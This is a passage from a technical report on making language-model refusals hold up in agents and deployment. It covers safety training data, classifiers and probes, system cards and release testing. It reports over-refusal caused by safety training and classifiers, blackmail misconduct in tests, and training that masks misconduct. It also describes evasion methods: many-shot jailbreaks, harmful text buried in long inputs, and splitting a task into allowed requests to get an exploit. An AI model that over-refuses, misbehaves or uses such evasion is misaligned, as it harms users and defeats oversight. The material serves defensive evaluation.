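The training carried over to tool use in three models. The share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by about 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo. These models still opened the page for 95–99% of benign requests, but even Mistral Nemo, which improved the most, also opened it for more than a quarter of harmful ones.

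The same training damaged the other four models. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls, but its benign calls fell to 81%. Qwen2.5 7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool for benign requests. Granite and Mistral could have looked like complete successes on a test with only harmful requests. The researchers trained each model once with a single recipe, so some of these failures might disappear with different settings.

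Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, trained on agent tasks instead. They listed sequences of actions that often occur in harmful activities, such as searching the web and then sending messages, and had a model turn each sequence into specific requests with simulated tools. They used the same sequences to write benign requests, including borderline ones such as legitimate security testing. The resulting dataset of 18,749 examples also included ordinary tool-use data from other sources. They tested three models on AgentHarm:

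| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0% → 79.5% | 0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

These are large gains, but over-refusal rose in all three models. Functionary refused more harmful tasks than the other two, and it also refused one in eight benign tasks. Qwen and Functionary probably scored higher on benign tasks because they had more practice with tools, so an evaluator who looks only at the score can miss the over-refusal. When the researchers removed their benign examples from Qwen's training, its benign score fell from 64% to about 35% and it refused more benign tasks.

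Some training examples for tool use can be made without running a model through a task. Zhang and colleagues paired harmful requests with a refusal, and had a model work through several steps with simulated tools only for the benign examples. The drawback is that the resulting data contains few examples of a model stopping partway through a job when the harm becomes apparent only after several tool calls.

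Training on whole runs can address this. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* describes an agent that plans, checks whether the next step is safe, and then either acts or refuses. Its training compares pairs of complete runs, so the model can learn from differences a single score might miss. The paper reports that harmful behavior fell by up to 50% across three models, while performance on benign tasks stayed the same or improved. The 50% figure is the best case, so new users of the method may see a smaller reduction.

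*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a shift in this field from training refusals alone to training for safety and usefulness together. One method, by Sha and colleagues, lets the agent ask the user to confirm a sensitive action instead of only complying or refusing. This could reduce over-refusal when the action is legitimate but risky. It does little against a user who wants the harm, since that user will confirm.

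### When cheap data has been enough

Chat data has carried over to tool use when the answers explained why an action was right and the chats dealt with the same underlying problem as the test. OpenAI's health experiment suggests that the chats don't always have to share the test's underlying problem. Training on documents has worked best when later examples demonstrated the same principles. Most of the successes come from tests of misconduct, where the model has to apply judgment it has seen explained. For refusals, plain chat data helped three small models and damaged four, while training with tools raised refusal rates in all three models tested but also caused some over-refusal.

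A team can use more than one kind of data. Three million tokens of advice would use a tenth of a 30-million-token budget and leave enough for about 2,000 agent runs of 13,400 tokens each.

It is harder to tell whether the chosen data has worked. If the training data resembles the test, a model can pass by learning what to do in that kind of scenario. Suppose that half of all candidate repairs are general and half are narrow. The chance that a repair is general, given that the model passes a test, is

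$$\Pr(\text{general} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{general})}{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{general}) + \Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{narrow})}$$

A test's value as evidence that a repair is general depends on how often a narrow repair would fail it. Suppose, for illustration, that a repair has a 50% chance of being general before it is tested. On a test that resembles the training data, general and narrow repairs might both pass 90% of the time, so passing leaves the chance at 50%. If narrow repairs pass only 20% of the time on a test unlike the training data, and general repairs still pass 90% of the time, passing raises the chance to 82%.

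Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Yet according to Kutasov and colleagues, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. They warn that training on test-like scenarios is risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The model trained on the 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misconduct on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, better than even the model trained on 85 million tokens of test-like data.

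A test can also become less reliable without entering the training data. A team that tries 30 datasets and keeps the one with the best score on a held-out test has partly fitted its choice to that test. The team should therefore use one set of tests to choose a dataset and save another set, with different tools and scenarios, for a single final check.

For refusals, a developer could compare several additions to the usual training mix, each with the same budget. With 3 million tokens, they might be:

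| Added data | Approximate number of examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data with no safety content | Same number of tokens |
| Refusals and benign answers in short chats | 6,000 |
| The same kind of chats with unused tools | 2,000 |
| Chats whose answers explain the reasons | 3,000, at twice the length |
| Agent runs, both harmful and benign | 220 |

The developer should then test each trained model on the same harmful and benign requests, both in chat and with the deployed tools. If a model trained on one of the chat datasets does as well as the model trained on agent runs on both kinds of request, the developer can spend the rest of the budget on more chats. If all the chat datasets improve refusals only in chat, the developer needs training data from the deployment configuration. Training each version with at least three random seeds would help separate the effect of the data from random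 variation between runs.

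## Adding safeguards at deployment without retraining

Many operators can't retrain the model they deploy because another company controls the weights or training costs too much. They can still change the model's input, add a check before it acts, or restrict what it can do.

### Instructions and warnings

The cheapest safeguard is a reminder in the system prompt. Gupta and colleagues ran their comparison of chat and tool use under three system prompts. These are the conditioned divergences:

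| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety reminders | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command-R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

The reminders nearly closed the gap in Gemma but had almost no effect in Mistral. With reminders, Qwen still made unsafe calls for more than a third of the requests it had refused in chat. Each figure is based on at most 128 requests, so small differences mean little. Encouraging tool use roughly doubled the divergence in Mistral and Command-R, so an operator who prompts an agent to be more active may also weaken its refusals.

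An operator can also add text to the user's input. Anil and colleagues tried this against a many-shot attack with 205 examples of compliance, which succeeded 61% of the time on Claude 2.0. Adding a warning before and after the prompt reduced that to 2%. Adding 20 examples of refusals before the prompt reduced it only to 54%, perhaps because the attack contained ten times as many examples. An operator would have to add more refusals as attacks got longer, but the same warning worked at every length tested.

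The researchers didn't measure how the warning affected responses to ordinary requests. It could well cause some over-refusal, as Fu and colleagues' instruction to look for combined harm did in GPT-5.2.

In long agent runs, the software can repeat the user's safety rules whenever a task resumes. In Shen and colleagues' test, repeating the rule prevented most of GPT-5.5's lapses. OpenAI's safety summaries apply a similar idea across separate chats.

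### A separate judgment before acting

With instructions alone, the model has to judge the request while it is also working on the task. SafeKeep, a safeguard that Pan and colleagues designed, separates the two:

1. Software rewrites the tool specifications as plain text, because the structured format weakens refusals.
2. The model reads the agent's instructions, the plain-text specifications and the request, and answers yes or no to whether carrying out the request would be unsafe.
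3. If the answer is no, the request goes to the ordinary agent with the original specifications. If it is yes, the software blocks the tools and starts the reply with a refusal, which the model completes.

This safeguard requires one extra call to the same model and no access to its weights. On AgentHarm, the average refusal rate for harmful tasks across four models rose from 23.8% to 70.6%.

To test whether the gain came simply from adding a check, the researchers ran a control that kept the same stages but left the specifications in their structured format during the judgment. The control reached only 45.0%, so about 21 points of the 47-point gain came from adding a check and the other 26 came from putting the specifications in plain text.

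The benign tasks matter here too. The paper gives each method's accuracy over equal numbers of harmful and benign tasks, so the share of benign tasks handled correctly is twice the accuracy minus the refusal rate. Each cell below gives harmful tasks refused, then benign tasks handled correctly:

| Model | No safeguard | Safety instructions | Check, structured format | Check, plain text (SafeKeep) |
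|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5%, 99% | 30%, 71% | 6%, 100% | 72%, 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11%, 98% | 46%, 94% | 37%, 97% | 73%, 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40%, 100% | 48%, 100% | 71%, 86% | 80%, 87% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39%, 94% | 43%, 93% | 66%, 57% | 57%, 87% |

SafeKeep's plain text probably improved GPT-5.4-mini's judgment too. The model refused more harmful tasks with the structured check than with SafeKeep, but with the check it also mishandled 43% of the benign tasks.

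SafeKeep reduced the share of benign tasks handled correctly from 98% to 89% on average. AgentHarm's benign tasks closely resemble its harmful ones, so I expect a smaller loss on ordinary traffic, but an operator would need to measure it.

A check on the initial request can also miss harm that becomes clear only partway through a job. *ToolSafe* (2026) addresses this by checking each tool call before it runs. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports that a check during execution beat system-prompt instructions by 2.8 to 7.7 points, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. That benchmark covers agents' mistakes in general, such as choosing the wrong tool, so it is only indirect evidence about harmful requests.

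### What current classifiers cost

A safety classifier is a separate, usually small, model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Using one as capable as the main model could double the cost of running the service. Developers therefore often use a cascade, in which a detector that needs very little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a better one.

Anthropic's system is the best documented. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Attackers got past it by eliciting replies that looked harmless when read without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads the reply together with the request. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the main model's activations, scores every exchange with almost no extra computation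 because the model has already computed those activations. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first version.

The first version added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. The new system's "relative compute overhead" of 3.5% is a share of the computing the previous generation added, not of the computing needed to run the model. If the previous generation still added about 23%, the new system would add less than 1%.

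The 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of all traffic flagged by mistake, since some of the flagged exchanges were presumably harmful. But false alarms aren't spread evenly. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened the margin within which classifiers block requests, accepting more false alarms to catch more harm. Blocked biology requests go to the less capable Opus 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that the model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, and attributes the drop to the safeguards. An operator with many scientists among its users should measure false alarms on their requests separately, because a low rate across all traffic could hide a high rate for them.

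The new system also did well against attackers. In about 1,700 hours of testing, people found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. This is only weak evidence of an improvement, because at the old rate testers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time.

### Classifiers trained on short text

Developers train most safety classifiers on short text, so the classifiers can have the same transfer problem as the models they protect. The clearest test is *LongGuard*, which hid harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and ran 15 classifier configurations. These are the shares of harmful inputs that four of them caught:

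| Classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 26% | 15% |

Across all 15, the share caught fell by 50 points on average, while accuracy on safe inputs barely changed. To test whether length itself caused the drop, the researchers filled the whole input with copies of the harmful passage. The share caught fell by only 18 points in that test, so most of the loss came from the harmless text around the passage.

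Splitting the input into chunks and flagging it if any chunk looks harmful recovers much of the loss. Chunking, with the chunk size adjusted to the input's length, raised the average F1 score of six classifiers from 65 to 82 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of harmful inputs caught with the share of alarms that were correct.) But a classifier that reads each chunk separately can't combine fragments of a harmful aim from different chunks. More chunks also mean more chances for a false alarm. If each chunk in a harmless 64-chunk document had an independent 0.5% chance of being flagged, the classifier would wrongly flag 27% of such documents.

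Google DeepMind found a similar failure in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on short requests, on requests inserted into very long prompts full of code, and on conversations that gradually became malicious:

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
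|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe, no long training prompts | 10% | 88% | 36% |
| Standard probe, long training prompts added | 9% | 1% | 29% |
| Redesigned probe, no long training prompts | 9% | 3% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify | 9% | 6% | 14% |

The redesigned probe scores each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower it. This helped nearly as much as training on long prompts, which raised training costs more than tenfold. Neither change fixed the multi-turn failures. The training data already included multi-turn attacks, so a lack of such examples can't fully explain these failures.

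Flash had the fewest multi-turn misses in the table, but running it on every request is expensive. Using it only when the probe's result was uncertain gave a lower overall error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The redesigned probe's false alarms were again uneven, at 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of legitimate security questions.

Classifiers also do poorly when agents use tools. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested classifiers on records of agents' work. Qwen3Guard 4B scored 38 out of 100 and Llama Guard 3 8B scored 52, measured by F1 averaged over the safe and unsafe labels. The researchers also built pairs of records that had identical messages and actions but different tool specifications, so that the call was unsafe in only one of the two. The classifiers did no better than chance on these pairs.

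Jiao and Anderson's probes, trained on agent records, scored 81 to 86. On benchmarks left out of the training data, the probes averaged only 63 to 66, compared with 61 for the best existing classifier. Most of their advantage therefore disappeared on unfamiliar records.

In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had more success with varied formats. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as single prompts, replies, conversations and agent records, then trained a small classifier to treat all versions of a case alike. Its F1 score rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules, and hardly changed on ordinary prompts and replies. The classifier has only 600 million parameters, so an operator who can't retrain the main model might still be able to train one like it.

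Some failures occur because the classifier doesn't receive the whole input. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examined a classifier that processed only the first 256 tokens. In a test that placed a document before the question and answer, this limit cut off both the question and the answer in every input longer than 1,000 tokens. An operator should check for truncation before testing more complicated explanations.

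### Limits on context and permissions

An operator can also lower the model's limit on input length. This rules out attacks that need longer inputs, but it also rules out long documents and long agent runs, which may be why people use the product.

An operator could limit permissions more narrowly by checking each tool call, before it runs, against fixed rules like the ones Gupta and colleagues used for scoring. The operator could then block any call that breaks a rule or ask a person to review it. These rules depend only on the contents of the call, so they work the same way regardless of the history's length or the model's precision. However, they would sometimes block benign calls, and they can't stop a harmful written answer.

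### Do gaps in the model still matter?

One view is that safety depends on the whole system, so if a model stops refusing some harmful requests, that matters less when another safeguard catches them. For example, if a model fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests and a classifier independently misses 10% of those, only 0.5% get through. Anthropic describes its classifiers as one of several safeguards, alongside access controls, the model's safety training and offline monitoring. Kramár and colleagues argue that monitoring is necessary because current training doesn't make refusals robust enough.

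But the same deployment conditions can weaken both the model and the classifier. Suppose long inputs double the model's failure rate to 10%, and the classifier is the standard probe, which misses 88% of long attacks. Then 8.8% of harmful requests get through, about 18 times as many as before. With the redesigned probe, which misses 3%, 0.3% would get through. I think the system-level view is right for a hosted service, but only if the operator has also tested the classifier in the deployment configuration.

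Classifiers also cover only what their developers built them to detect. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it does nothing about a request for help with fraud. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that classifiers for agents mostly look for forbidden actions and so can fail to notice when an agent skips a required step.

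A developer that releases a model's weights can't rely on outside safeguards, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter, as in Agarwal's tests of Kimi K3's released weights. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the model but can't make anyone use it. The only remaining safeguard is whatever refusal behavior the released model still has, and even that can change when someone quantizes or fine-tunes the model.

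## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for release

An operator that buys access to a model usually has the developer's system card and whatever tests it can run itself. Even a 200-page card can leave out the configuration the operator plans to use.

### What two system cards cover

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both date from September 2026. Their sections on harmful requests cover these configurations:

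| Configuration | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed requests | 16 policy areas in seven languages | Difficult production examples, known jailbreaks |
| Multiple turns | Simulated users with written goals and tactics | Attackers that adapt to the replies |
| Tools | Coding, computer use, influence campaigns | Harmful actions, including through chat plugins |
| Long inputs | No separate section | No separate section |
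| Reasoning | Always on | No separate comparison of settings |
| Numerical precision | No separate section | No separate section |

Both developers may have run tests they didn't publish, so a customer whose product handles long documents should ask them for refusal results on documents of that length.

Coverage also varies within a model family, so a reader can't assume that a later model went through the same tests as the first. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section on harmful requests to agents but no separate one on multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has the multi-turn section but not the agent one.

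### The same model with and without a system prompt

Anthropic scored four models both through its API without a system prompt and on its consumer site, claude.ai, with one. It left out the extra safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time probes. These are the single-turn results:

| Model | Harmful requests answered harmfully: API → claude.ai | Benign requests refused: API → claude.ai |
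|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.3% → 0.5% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% → 1.5% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.3% → 0.8% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% → 0.5% | 0.01% → 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest failure rate of the four models on the API and nearly tied for the lowest on claude.ai. A company that builds on the API with its own system prompt can't use either figure, because neither was measured with that prompt. The failures also tend to be mild, because Anthropic grades conservatively. Many of the flagged responses refused the explicit request, then gave related practical detail while discouraging the activity. Counting refusal phrases would probably miss these failures.

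In child-safety tests through the API, Fable 5.1 handled 99.9% of single-turn harmful requests without causing harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of multi-turn conversations, give or take six points. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the conversations used different requests and gave the model several chances to fail. But Anthropic's reviewers also found, across several subjects, that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. On claude.ai, with the system prompt, the model passed every child-safety conversation.

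Other details affect how much weight a figure can bear:

- Where users can switch reasoning on or off, Anthropic combines the two settings. If a model failed 1% of the time with reasoning and 5% without it, an equal mix would show 3%, which describes neither.
- Anthropic's test of influence operations has 160 conversations from 16 scenarios. If conversations from the same scenario always ended the same way, a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 17%, rather than 2%.
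- OpenAI built its production benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly, and its fixed jailbreaks were designed to defeat earlier models. A new model will tend to look better than its predecessors on such prompts even if it is no safer overall. OpenAI reduces this problem by taking half of the jailbreaks from an attacker that it didn't use to generate training data.
- OpenAI later corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had run the test with the wrong configuration.

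OpenAI also cautions in the card's alignment section that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies to refusals.

### Testing the model and the system separately

A developer needs test results both with and without a model's safeguards, as an outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of the model that shared a checkpoint but had different safeguards. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. Previous models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused more often under similar conditions. The versions with full production safeguards refused every time, so testing only the finished product would have missed the low refusal rate.

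OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. This is good, but a fix like this also needs a new test on benign requests.

SecureBio got access on October 26 and reported its first findings four days later. It received the updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. A three-week test would not have fitted into the eleven days between receiving the updated versions and the release.

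### What official texts ask for

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) covers models that could pose systemic risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's obligations bind companies either way. Signatories agree to evaluate a model in ways that match its expected use, including its scaffold and tools, and to update their safety report when the model changes materially. The chapter's examples of such changes include further training, new tools and more computing at the time of use. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework is meant to satisfy.

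In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organizations to demonstrate performance under conditions similar to deployment. In its guidance on evaluating misuse safeguards (2025), the UK AI Security Institute advises developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, gather evidence that they achieve it, and plan to reassess them after release.

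These texts support testing in the deployment configuration, but none of them sets a maximum failure rate for refusals. Under the code, signatories define for themselves which risks are acceptable. The code also focuses on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a developer could follow it and still know little about how its agent handles a request for help with fraud.

### Setting the limits

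The developer should set its limits before it sees any results, and a practical procedure has four steps:

1. Sort harmful requests by severity and set an acceptable failure rate for each group. Anthropic judges the severity of a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it.
2. Test the full deployment configuration, and require the upper confidence limit on the failure rate, rather than the observed rate, to be below the acceptable one.
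3. Set a limit on the loss of benign performance and apply the confidence limit there as well.
4. List the changes that will require a new test.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a failure. When Trajectory Labs, a testing company, attacked Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, it reported 11 possible breaks. In ten, the testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without revealing the overall aim. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, each with help from a less capable model. These four count as failures if the limit applies to everything a user can assemble from separate requests, but not if it applies only to each request on its own.

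A developer that releases weights can set limits for the builds and scaffolds it publishes and state that its results apply only to those.

### A worked case

The numbers in this case are invented. A company plans to release an agent that reads contracts and sends emails. It will run with four-bit weights, a 200,000-token window and low reasoning effort. The company expects 100 severe harmful requests a month, such as requests for help with weapons, and 2,000 moderate ones, such as fraud. It limits the failure rate to 0.3% for severe requests and 3% for moderate ones, which means accepting up to about one severe failure every three months and 60 moderate ones every month. Writing out these totals helps the company check whether the percentages are acceptable.

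The company tests three versions of the agent. Brackets give the 95% upper limit:

| Test | Limit | No added check | Check on every tool call | Check for severe harm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 severe requests | 0.3% | 1 failure (0.47%) | 0 failures (0.3%) | 0 failures (0.3%) |
| 500 moderate requests | 3% | 7 failures (2.6%) | 3 failures (1.5%) | 6 failures (2.4%) |
| 1,000 benign tasks | 3-point drop | Baseline | 2.5-point drop (3.8) | 0.8-point drop (1.8) |

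The first version fails because of a single harmful response. Its observed failure rate of 0.1% is well below the limit, but 1,000 runs can't rule out a rate above 0.3%. The second version fixes this but does worse on benign tasks. It fails 45 tasks that the first version completed and completes 20 that the first version failed, and the true drop could be greater than three points. The third version meets all three limits.

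However, the company has now had three chances to pass the severe test by luck. To keep the overall risk of wrongly passing at about 5%, it should divide that 5% among the three attempts, which raises the requirement from 1,000 severe requests without a failure to about 1,360. The third version therefore needs about 360 more without a failure before release. The company should use new requests each time, because the repair may have been fitted to the old ones.

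### When full testing costs too much

The obvious objection is cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Without discounts for repeated input, a run with ten steps of 100,000 input tokens each and 5,000 output tokens in total would cost $8.20. The 2,500 runs for one version would cost about $20,500, and repeating them in all 32 combinations of five settings would cost up to $656,000. Short chats would cost much less.

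Many companies can therefore afford to test the full deployment configuration, but often not every combination. A cheap screen can help them choose which other combinations to test fully. Screening all 32 combinations with 50 harmful requests each takes 1,600 runs and costs at most about $13,000. For each combination, the screen has a 78% chance of finding at least one failure if the true failure rate is 3%, but only a 14% chance if the rate is 0.3%. It can find large problems, but a clean result is only weak evidence of safety on severe requests.

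Timm and colleagues provide some evidence for screening. For the two models they could break, success rates from randomly combined jailbreaks closely tracked those from combinations designed by an expert, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairs of model and subject. Random search therefore pointed to the right weak spots. But it badly understated how weak they were:

| Model | Random: successes in 1,000 | Expert: successes in 500 |
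|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |

A jailbreak counts as a success here if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one subject. The expert's combinations succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones for Grok and 26 times as often for Gemini. A developer could use the random results to decide where to look first, but not to estimate the failure rate.

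Screens that measure something other than refusals in the deployed setting have been less reliable. Quality scores missed nine quantized builds that had lost many of their refusals, and chat-like tests missed the misconduct that remained in agentic tasks after Anthropic's chat-only repair. A screen should use harmful requests in the configuration it is screening. Fully testing a few combinations in which the screen found nothing is also worthwhile, because otherwise the developer won't learn what the screen misses. The full deployment configuration needs a complete test whatever the screen finds.

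### Changes that require a new test

| Change | Minimum new test |
|---|---|
| New tool or scaffold | Harmful and benign requests with the new tools attached, including ordinary chats if users will have the tools there |
| Longer context window | Several lengths between the old limit and the new one |
| New number format for weights or cache | Matched comparison with the original build, in each major language |
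| New effort setting | Explicit and inferred harm at that setting |
| New system prompt or classifier | The full deployment configuration, including benign requests |
| Further training | All of the tests above |

Some changes are easy to overlook because the model's name stays the same. Claude Fable 5.2 has an optional fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast. The speed alone needn't affect refusals, but an operator should ask whether the mode changes anything else about how the model runs, such as the number format, and test the mode separately if Anthropic can't rule that out. OpenAI added an appendix to its GPT-6 Astra card when it launched dots, always-on agents that run on the same model.

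Changes made just before a launch can also make earlier test results out of date. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's system card, reports that OpenAI changed where both models refuse high-risk requests after finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. Refusal rates measured before that change, whether for harmful or benign requests, no longer describe the released models.

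The model that answers a prompt can also change. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event. An evaluator who doesn't check that log could attribute a refusal by Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. If the developer replaces the fallback model, the operator should retest the requests sent to it.
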